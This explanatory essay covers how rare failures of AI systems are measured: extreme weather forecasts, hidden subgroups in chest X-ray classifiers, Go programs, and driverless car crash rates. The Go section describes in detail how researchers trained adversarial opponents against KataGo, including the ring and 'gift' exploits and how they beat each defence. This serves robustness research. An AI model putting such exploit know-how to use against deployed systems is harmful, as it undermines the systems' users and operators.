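| Either forecast or the observed rain was at least 20 mm | B does the same, and otherwise raises low forecasts to 19.9 mm in case heavy rain falls |
| A forecast at least 20 mm | B can't exploit it, but A can avoid any comparison by staying below 20 mm |

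A developer could also exploit Zhang and colleagues' rule, which is not on this list and counts a case only when both models forecast a record. Suppose model A forecasts 30 mm and model B's developers expect 19 mm, just short of a record. An honest forecast of 19 mm would exclude the case, so they could forecast 20 mm to include it, expecting to win easily.

Lerch and colleagues, however, call selection by forecast unproblematic. They have a different use in mind, checking whether a forecaster's own statements are reliable. Rain should average 30 mm over all the days for which a reliable forecaster predicts 30 mm. It need not average 30 mm if those days are also selected by a rival's forecast, because the rival may have extra information. Their argument therefore does not fully cover Zhang and colleagues' check.

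There is no sign that anyone tuned GraphCast or HRES to exploit the check, so the practical problem is what it leaves out. Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar check on two-day forecasts for 2020, using a coarser grid and the standard version of GraphCast. These are the typical errors in wind speed, in metres per second:

| Cases selected | Graded against | GraphCast | HRES |
|---|---|---|---|
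| Records in ERA5 | ERA5 | 1.59 | 1.35 |
| Both models forecast a record | ERA5 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| Records in ECMWF's analyses | ECMWF's analyses | 1.52 | 1.01 |
| Both models forecast a record | ECMWF's analyses | 1.00 | 0.98 |

HRES's clear lead on wind records disappears when the comparison includes only records that both models forecast. This doesn't show that GraphCast is better for wind, because the comparison leaves out every record GraphCast failed to forecast. GraphCast caught only 22% of the wind records in ERA5, compared with 43% for HRES. Selecting only observed records leaves out false alarms, which were more common for HRES. About 75% of the wind records it forecast did not occur in ERA5, compared with 38% for GraphCast.

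For heat, the ranking still depended on the reference data under the joint selection, so the choice of reference mattered more than the dilemma. Zhang and colleagues' stronger defence is their separate comparison of records caught and false alarms, which counts both kinds of error and does not depend on the disputed check.

### Choosing the threshold, the weight and the neighbourhood

Taggart's solution ("Option 5") is to score every case with a rule that emphasizes extremes. Lerch and colleagues had seen no obvious way to do this for forecasts of a single amount. Taggart showed how to split squared error at any threshold into two scores, one for low amounts and one for high amounts. Under each score, the best strategy is still to forecast the expected amount. In one simulated example, two systems had nearly the same mean squared error, but one was significantly better above the threshold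 and the other below it.

The weight in such a score represents the people who use the forecast. Taggart imagines many users, each of whom acts when the forecast exceeds a personal threshold, and the score averages what they lose by not having a perfect forecast. A weight that starts at 20 mm counts only users who act at 20 mm or more, so a city whose drains overflow at 15 mm would need a weight that starts lower. The weight can also rise gradually to cover users with different needs.

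Two sound scores with the same threshold can penalize a false alarm very differently. With a threshold of 20 mm, threshold-weighted absolute error gives a penalty of 10 both for forecasting no rain when 30 mm falls and for forecasting 30 mm on a dry day. Taggart's version of squared error gives a penalty of 100 for the miss and 500 for the false alarm, because users who prepared for heavy rain lose more the drier the day turns out to be. Both scores reward honest forecasts, the first of the median and the second of the mean. Neither score's penalties are based on the actual cost of a flood or an unnecessary evacuation.

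A higher threshold focuses the test on more dangerous rain but leaves fewer events for comparing models. The threshold can be a fixed amount, which may suit the design of a drain or a dam, or a local percentile, which identifies rain that is unusual for the place. Testers need to choose it before they see the results, or they could pick the threshold at which a favoured model wins.

The right neighbourhood size depends on how people read the forecast. At the 99th percentile, someone who reads only the grid value for their town would have done better with GraphCast. A meteorologist who considers all the rain forecast within a few tens of kilometres would have done better with HRRR at short lead times. The neighbourhood score does not depend on how the rain is arranged inside the rectangle, so a solid band of storms gets the same score as the same amounts of rain scattered at random, although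 a meteorologist would read them very differently.

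## Chest X-rays and failures inside an unlabelled subgroup

Researchers can break down weather forecast errors by region without collecting more data, because every forecast has a place and a date. Medical images often lack the labels for a similar breakdown. A classifier can fail on a group of patients without anyone noticing if nobody has recorded what those patients have in common. This problem is known as *hidden stratification*.

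The best-known example concerns *pneumothorax*, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors often insert a tube called a chest drain to let the air out, and the drain is visible on later X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a copy of a well-known 2017 neural network trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. In the test set, 80% of the images with a pneumothorax also showed a drain, so the network could find most cases by detecting the drain. But doctors have already diagnosed and treated patients who have a drain. The network was much worse at finding untreated cases, which can be fatal.

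### What the AUC hid

The usual metric for such classifiers is the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random image with a pneumothorax than to a random image without one, with ties counting as half. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Pneumothorax images | AUC | Share of the network's positive calls that were right |
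|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

The network ranked the wrong image higher in about 6% of comparisons for treated patients and 23% for untreated ones. The last column exaggerates the difference between the groups because collapsed lungs are probably much more common among patients with drains, so a positive result is more likely to be right for them even if the classifier is equally good in both groups.

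If both subgroups were compared with the same healthy images, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of their AUCs, 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.77 = 0.91. The published figure is 0.87, probably because the researchers also split the images without a pneumothorax by whether a drain was present. The overall AUC would then include comparisons between images of an untreated pneumothorax and images of a drain without a pneumothorax, which a network that relies on drains will often rank in the wrong order.

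### Three ways to look for hidden subgroups

In *schema completion*, an expert lists the subgroups that matter in advance and labels the test images accordingly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a network that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. The network found 98.1% of the 643 fractures in the test, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (breaks through the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 fractures that were subtle on the X-ray. The method can't reveal a subgroup that the expert didn't think of, and new treatments can make the list out of date.

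*Error auditing* starts from the system's mistakes. A radiologist reviewing the pneumothorax network's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. Auditing takes less work than labelling everything in advance, but an auditor can easily overlook a rare subgroup that contributes only a few errors.

The remaining approach is to group the images with an algorithm and then look for groups with many errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the network's internal representations of the pneumothorax images. Drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing the two would have had a good chance of spotting the problem. The same method failed on MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays. The network there was unusually good at images with metal hardware, but hardware was about equally common in the two clusters (29% and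 26%).

A later commercial system seems to have avoided the drain problem. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested Annalise CXR, a system trained to detect 124 findings, including drains. Its AUC for ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in cases without a drain. Nine of the paper's eleven authors worked for the company that developed the system, though Oakden-Rayner was one of the other two. The test images came from the same population as the training images.

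Seah and colleagues accepted a subgroup's result if its AUC was no more than 0.05 below the overall figure, allowing for sampling error. That margin is generous for such an accurate system, because it would let the share of wrongly ranked pairs rise from 1.9% to 6.9%. AUC dropped most, to 0.968, for patients who were not upright. Position was also the only trait tested that the developers had not labelled in training. This fits the idea that labels prevent such failures, but a pneumothorax is also harder to see when a patient is lying down.

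### Automatic discovery, step by step

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method for finding failing subgroups without labels, and many newer methods build on it. A separate network first turns each image into a vector, a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar vectors. The network learned from images paired with text, so it can also turn phrases such as "chest drain" into vectors that can be compared with the image vectors.

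The next step clusters the images by both content and error. Let *u* be an image's vector, *y* its true label and *ŷ* the classifier's prediction. How well the image fits cluster *j* depends on

$$P(u \mid j)\,\big[P(y \mid j)\,P(\hat{y} \mid j)\big]^{\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0, the method groups images by content alone. A higher γ gives more weight to whether images share a label and a prediction, so images that the classifier gets wrong in the same way end up together. If γ is too high, the method puts all the missed cases in one cluster, even if they have nothing else in common.

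Domino then describes each cluster using phrases whose vectors match it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) instead gives a vision-language model a collage of images from each cluster and asks for five words describing them. Either way, the description is only a hypothesis. Testing it requires collecting new images that fit the description and measuring the error rate on them.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they knew which subgroup the classifier failed on. They caused these failures by making the subgroup rare in training, giving it wrong labels or creating a misleading correlation like the one with drains. In some settings they simulated the classifier's predictions instead. Domino found the subgroup in 36% of settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced its exact name in 35%. In the other 64%, it missed the subgroup even though the data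 contained examples of it.

### Results since 2025

Newer methods do better on planted failures, but not by enough to make it reassuring when a search finds no failing subgroup. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that links each image to its nearest neighbours and searches for a set of images that is both densely linked and full of errors. On average, 47–61% of the top ten images in a group discovered by this method belonged to the planted subgroup, depending on the type of failure, compared with 36–53% for Domino.

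In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) planted failures in chest X-ray classifiers and added radiologists' reports and technical data to Domino's vectors. The table's baseline is the share of all misclassified images that belonged to the planted subgroup.

| Planted failure | Baseline | Images only | Images and technical data |
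|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, misleading correlation with support devices | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Enlarged heart, few side views in training | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Any finding, wrong labels on front views | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

For wrong labels, the method was hardly better than looking through all the mistakes. The technical data record which view each X-ray shows, which explains the good result for side views. A hospital that already records the relevant trait can just break down the results by it.

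Subgroup discovery can find failures that recorded attributes miss. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compared a simplified Domino with a breakdown by 20 recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other conditions. On 22,281 chest X-rays, the simplified Domino consistently found subgroups with less than 60% accuracy, while most subgroups had about 90%. The breakdown by recorded attributes showed no accuracy that low. In a set of skin images, one discovered subgroup of 721 harmless and 17 malignant lesions had 5% accuracy.

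The skin result is less alarming than its 5% accuracy suggests. Since 98% of the lesions in that group are harmless, the classifier must have called nearly all of them malignant. When a disease is rare, most of the images that a classifier flags will usually be false alarms. The method groups images partly by the classifier's prediction, so a cluster of flagged images will usually have low accuracy. The finding is useful only if the lesions also share a visible trait. Bissoto and colleagues report that the skin clusters matched features such as colour and size. The X-ray clusters matched the recorded attributes poorly, which may mean that they reflect something unrecorded or that they have no simple description.

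Discovery also depends on what the vectors contain. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that networks learn in training to ignore details that don't matter for their task, such as small differences in how a machine took the image. If those differences cause errors, clustering the learned vectors may never reveal those errors. The number of clusters matters too, and *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that researchers often choose it by rule of thumb. According to *HiBug2* (2025), the field has no standard evaluation, and real data come with no list of true failures to check against.

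### Could the worst subgroup be bad luck?

Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on every kind of image, and a tester divides 5,000 images into 100 subgroups of 50. The average subgroup will have five errors, but the worst will typically have 11, for an accuracy of 78%. The tester could easily mistake this 12-point gap, which is due to chance, for a real failure. The mistake is even more likely if the method uses the errors to form the subgroups.

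The best way to check whether a suspected subgroup's low score was luck is to test it on new images. If it was luck, the expected accuracy on those images is 90%. If the subgroup's true accuracy is 80%, a test on 50 new images at the usual 5% significance level will detect the difference 56% of the time, and a test on 200 will detect it about 99% of the time. Bissoto and colleagues partly did this by forming the clusters on one set of images and measuring accuracy on another. The large gaps they found are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although using new images doesn't remove the problem of clustering by prediction.

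Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, show how often such hypotheses are wrong. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of everyday photos on which an object detector did badly, and described where it failed. The researchers then collected photos matching each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that type of object.

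Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching photos, 51% were correct. The figure was 73% for groups found by Domino, 49% for another method called PlaneSpot and 35% for random sets of mistakes. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos shown were hardly more reliable than the rest. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick out the failures within a group, so a user sees 20 similar photos, many of which the detector got wrong, but not the similar photos it got right.

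New images can be hard to get for rare conditions. According to *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023), it is unrealistic to expect a held-out dataset to contain the unusual cases where systematic errors are most likely. A tester without new data can correct for the number of comparisons. The simplest method, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 subgroups, the level falls from 5% to 0.05%, and a subgroup of 50 needs at least 14 errors to count as a failure. This nearly eliminates false discoveries in the example, but a subgroup with a true accuracy of 80% would be missed 89% of the time.

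For the hip-fracture data, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list nine subgroups, so the corrected significance threshold is about 0.56%. The network missed about seven of the 81 cervical fractures, which would happen by chance only about 0.1% of the time at its overall miss rate. It missed about four of the 38 subtle fractures, which is right at the threshold. But a radiologist would expect subtle fractures to be harder to detect, so that finding needs less statistical support than one from a search with no prior expectation.

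Correcting for multiple comparisons favours safety when the developer has to prove that a subgroup is fine. Seah and colleagues adjusted their confidence intervals for eight comparisons, and the wider intervals made it harder for the system to pass. When the aim is to find failures, the same kind of correction makes it easier for a system to pass.

*Shrinkage* moves each subgroup's score towards the overall average, and moves small subgroups the most. If *a* is the subgroup's measured accuracy and *m* the overall accuracy, the estimate is

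$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(a-m),$$

where τ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies across subgroups and σ is the standard deviation due to sampling. For 50 images at 90% accuracy, σ is 4.2 points. If τ is 3 points, the fraction is one third, so a measured accuracy of 78% becomes 86%. With 500 images it becomes 80%. In the example where all subgroups are equally good, τ is zero and every estimate returns to 90%.

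Shrinkage gives better estimates on average, but it assumes that the subgroups are broadly alike. With the same τ, it would raise the estimate for a subgroup of 50 from a measured accuracy of 50% to 77%, even though sampling error could hardly explain such a low score. Someone looking for a localized catastrophe should therefore use shrinkage to decide which subgroups to check next, and keep the raw counts.

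### Training for the worst group

Once developers know of a failing subgroup, they can try to fix it with worst-group training, which minimizes the highest loss of any group:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\theta)\mid g\right],$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters, *g* for a group and ℓ for the loss. In practice, the training program gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and adjusts the network to reduce the weighted total. For the pneumothorax network there would be four groups, because an image can show a pneumothorax or not and a drain or not.

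Someone would first have to know that drains matter and then label them in the training images, which is far more work than labelling a test set. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes methods that need fewer labels. JTT trains a network, finds the images it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on them. DFR retrains only the network's last layer and needs group labels for a much smaller set of images.

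Giving more weight to mistakes can make a model worse when the labels are wrong. According to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, the original MURA labels marked only 60% of the images with degenerative joint disease as abnormal. A network that correctly called the other 40% abnormal would be marked wrong, and JTT would give those images more weight in training it to call them normal.

### What regulators ask for and developers publish

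The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that a device's labelling explain performance across important subgroups, generally by patient characteristics (such as sex, age, race, ethnicity and disease severity), by site and by the equipment used to collect the data. It also recommends confidence intervals for all performance estimates. The final version is on the second-priority "B-list" of an FDA guidance agenda. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

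A developer could follow the draft's list of examples and still miss the drain problem, because the list doesn't include treatment. Breakdowns by patient characteristics can also suggest the wrong cause. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that a mammography model was more likely to miss abnormalities with a distorted tissue pattern, even after allowing for race, age and breast density. Race had no significant association with missed abnormalities.

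Public documents rarely include even basic breakdowns. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the public records of 903 devices listed by August 2024. Only 505 reported a clinical performance study. Of those studies, 29% gave information on subgroups by sex and 23% by age. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no approved product in Japan with published results by age, sex or ethnicity. Only three gave results by equipment maker, and one of these, a lung nodule detector, found 65% of nodules on one brand of scanner and 69% on another. Developers may have given regulators results that they didn't publish, but hospitals can't use those when choosing a system.

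Independent tests suggest that products in use perform differently from place to place. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* tested one product in two countries, using CT scans to confirm what was on the X-rays. The product's performance varied between hospitals, and it did better on conspicuous findings, including pneumothorax, than on subtle or diffuse ones.

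Many of the studies behind these devices are too small for a useful breakdown by subgroup. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices, and the median sample size among those that reported one was 300. A subgroup with 10% of the patients would have 30. If the device were right on 27 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 74% to 97%, which is compatible with both excellent performance and errors in about one in four patients.

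## Go programs that beat champions and lose to one strategy

The failures in the earlier sections occurred in ordinary weather and among ordinary patients. A game-playing program also has opponents, who can steer it towards positions it handles badly. The best-studied example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. A program first beat a top professional in a formal match in 2016. In 2022, researchers built an opponent that almost always beat one of the strongest Go programs but lost to beginners.

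### One number for every player

The usual measure of strength in Go and chess is the *Elo rating*, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. Each player has a single number *R*, and the gap between two players' numbers predicts how often A will beat B:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A player 200 points ahead should win 76% of games, and one 400 points ahead should win 91%. After each game the winner gains points and the loser drops points, and the change is larger when the result was unexpected.

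The Elo formula assumes that one number can put all players in order. The odds of winning are 10 to the power of the rating gap divided by 400, so odds multiply along a chain of players. If A beats B at odds of 10 to 1 and B beats C at 10 to 1, then A must beat C at 100 to 1. Elo ratings therefore can't describe a cycle like the one in rock, paper, scissors, where rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock.

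A rating is also an average over the opponents a player meets. Suppose a program wins ten of every 11 games against opponents who all have the same rating, which puts it 400 points above them. If one game in 1,000 were against an opponent with that same rating who always beat it, the program's rating would fall by about two points.

### An opponent trained against one program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing millions of games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in *visits* per move. Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's Elo rating at 4,500 with about 512 visits, compared with 3,845 for the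 top human at the time. Under the Elo formula, that human would have a 2% chance of beating KataGo.

The attacking program was trained in much the same way as KataGo, with two changes. First, it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Second, when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network but couldn't see its internal parameters. An untrained program would lose every game to the full-strength KataGo, so training began against an early, weak version and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker's win rate rose.

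The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It worked only when KataGo used little or no search. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker, which found a more serious weakness and won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. With ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the second attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

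The second attacker places a small group of stones that looks doomed and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones join up in a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. In a game that Wang and colleagues analysed in detail, until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find.

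The ring itself seems to cause the error. In one position from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring but doesn't change the best next move or the likely winner. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

### What the defeat does to a rating

The attacker is a very weak Go player. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it had a beginner's rank, around 17 kyu. These results may slightly understate its strength, because it chose its moves as if its human opponents were KataGo.

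By the Elo formula, winning 97.3% of games against KataGo puts the attacker about 620 points above it, and therefore far above every human. But the attacker's games against humans put it near the bottom of the scale. Averaging the two ratings doesn't resolve this conflict. If three players each beat the next in a circle 97% of the time and play equal numbers of games, their best-fitting Elo ratings are identical and predict a 50% win rate for every pairing.

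Elo still works well for ordinary opponents, and Wang and colleagues used it to estimate KataGo's strength. Their estimate links several programs and human players in a chain, and they state that it assumes the ratings are transitive. KataGo's rating is a fair guide to how it will do against a professional who plays normally, but it doesn't show how badly KataGo can do against other opponents.

Game theorists use *exploitability* for that limit. It is the gap between what perfect play would score and what a player scores against the opponent best suited to beat it. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates it exactly for games small enough to solve, because tests against fixed opponents can give brittle programs high scores. Go has around 10^172 possible positions, too many to calculate exploitability exactly, but any successful attack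 gives a minimum value for it. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, perfect play scores 0.5 on average over both colours. KataGo scored 0.027 against the attacker, so its exploitability was at least 0.473 out of a possible 0.5.

People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned it from the attacker's games. Pelrine then won 14 of 15 games against the top program on the same server, a version of KataGo that the team had no part in. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about these games, puts Pelrine at about the level of an international master in chess. Other players have since used the strategy to beat several other leading Go programs.

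### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

This kind of fault should be easy to fix in Go, because programs play far better than humans, only a few hundred moves are legal at any time, and people can explain the trick to a novice. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

KataGo's developer had already tried the first. From December 2022, a small share of the program's practice games started from hand-picked ring positions. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker, and a new attacker then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The older type combines information from small patches of the board, and KataGo's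 developer had suggested that it might judge groups by a local rule that fails on large rings.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions in training, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
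| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, continuing the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Same | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The computing power in the last row looks high only because the transformer had little training. The attacker was an existing one that was trained further, using less computing power than it took to train the transformer.

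Each defence worked well against the attacks it was designed for. After KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attackers to its training data, one attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to zero in 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older attacker for another 293 days on one graphics processor, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring. A developer who tested only with known attacks would have missed this weakness. Humans find the variants equally easy to defend against.

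Failed attacks were also poor evidence of safety. After the nine rounds, two separately trained attackers won only 4% and 5% of games against the defended program at 4,096 visits, and their progress had stalled, but another attacker won 59% at the same setting. The original ring attacker had also made little progress for a few hundred processor-days before it suddenly improved.

Tseng and colleagues concluded that the defences make attacks harder but don't prevent them. Since blocking any single known attack takes little computing power, they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. The bottleneck is finding attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them in the nine rounds. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents. The transformer result weakens the theory that network design causes the vulnerability,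 and *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI, suggests self-play as a possible cause. A program that practises only against itself may never need to learn about rings.

### Go in 2026

Later designs have reduced the weakness without removing it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined the two types of network and cut the original ring attacker's average chance of success from 70% to 24%. But this measures resistance to an old attack, and every defence that Tseng and colleagues tested did well against old attacks but poorly against newly trained ones. KataGo's developers released their first official version with transformer support in July 2026 and added the first transformer networks to its training in August. The new networks are stronger and more efficient, but the earlier transformer's losses give little reason to expect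 the change alone to fix the problem.

KataGo is still extremely hard to beat with ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against it with a two-stone head start. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points by cautiously protecting his early lead. He won the third by 11.5 points, according to a Korean report, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). Pelrine, a much weaker player, had beaten an older version of KataGo while giving it a nine-stone head start.

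In August the former champion Ke Jie, who lost all three games of a 2017 match against Google's AlphaGo, discussed the weakness on a livestream. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that Ke said people can now beat the best programs by pretending to be hopeless at Go, even after giving the programs nine stones. This is one player's remark and not a test of the current KataGo, but it fits the earlier results.

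Researchers now train attackers to test game-playing systems in general. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers froze programs produced by several training methods and trained an opponent against each. Training against other learning players made most programs harder to exploit, but each program eventually lost more than half its games to the opponent trained against it.

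### Rare in ordinary play, easy to reach on purpose

Large rings are normally very rare in Go, which is probably why the fault went unnoticed through KataGo's tens of millions of practice games and three years of public use. If the fault decided one ordinary game in a million, for example, a test of 3,000 random games would have a 0.3% chance of including such a game, even though the attacker triggers the fault in nearly every game.

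A failure's *natural frequency* is how often it occurs in ordinary use. Its *reachability* is how often someone who is trying can cause it, and it depends on how much they can spend:

$$\text{reachability}(c) = \max_{\text{attackers costing at most } c} \Pr(\text{failure}).$$

A larger random sample gives a better estimate of the natural frequency but doesn't measure reachability. Tseng and colleagues measure reachability as the least computing power needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. An experiment can only put an upper limit on this amount, because someone may find an attack that needs less. Once an attack has succeeded, repeating it takes far less computing power, since Pelrine needed only the game records and no computer assistance.

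If a share *h* of games are against attackers who succeed with probability *s*, and the natural frequency is *f*, the overall failure rate is

$$(1-h)f + hs.$$

If *f* is one in a million and *s* is 97%, one attacker per million games nearly doubles the failure rate, and one per thousand games multiplies it by about 970.

The best argument for not worrying much about such failures is that only *f* matters when *h* is zero. Most people use KataGo to practise or to review their games, and a blind spot that appears once in a million games matters little to them. The argument is even stronger for weather models, because the weather doesn't adapt to exploit a forecast's weaknesses. Money spent looking for rare failures in those models might do more good if it were spent on common ones.

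The argument also holds only if people keep using the system in the usual way. An early version of KataGo, playing without search, lost every game to a program that chose legal moves at random. Strong players would never have revealed that fault, but a child who had just learned the rules might have. Even a tiny *f* can be too high if one failure is catastrophic, as the rule of three showed for systems with a billion uses.

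The argument fails where someone gains from causing the failure and can try repeatedly. A low *h* in the past is then weak reassurance, because publishing an attack can raise *h* overnight. Hardly anyone tried to build rings against Go programs before 2022, but by 2026 a former champion was explaining the idea to a livestream audience.

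## Driverless cars, school buses and near misses

Few people try to make a driverless car crash, so its safety depends mainly on how often it fails in ordinary traffic. Fatal crashes are too rare to measure that failure rate quickly. Americans drive nearly 100 million miles per road death, and a company's cars would have to drive about three times that far without a death to show that they match that rate. A fleet can also have an excellent crash record while its cars repeatedly break a rule that protects children.

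### Hundreds of millions of miles

In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much driving it would take to show that driverless cars are safe. They started from a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

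If one death occurs during testing, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving before driverless cars go on sale can't by itself show that they are safe enough.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This almost equals RAND's figure, but those miles included a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed someone in one of the others. The national death rate also includes rural roads and motorways, so it is a poor benchmark for city taxis.

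Injuries are far more common than deaths, which makes them easier to compare. Waymo publishes these crash rates per million miles, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

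The top row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where the benchmark predicts about 58. A count that small can vary a lot by chance, so the reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The other rows are based on about 80 and 180 Waymo crashes, so their percentages are more precise.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage data for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts it for where in each city its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. But the benchmark does not account for the time of day. Waymo acknowledges that human crash rates are usually higher late at night and that the available mileage data are annual averages. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars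 drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, so the comparison can't show how they would do elsewhere.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, also found fewer crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reported that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only the 64 crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

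The IIHS result varied widely by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies cover different periods and kinds of crash, so they don't contradict each other, but the gap shows how much the result depends on which crashes researchers count.

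Waymo also breaks its results down by type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. They had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, 93% fewer than the expected 93. None of these categories separates out driving near school buses.

### Passing stopped school buses

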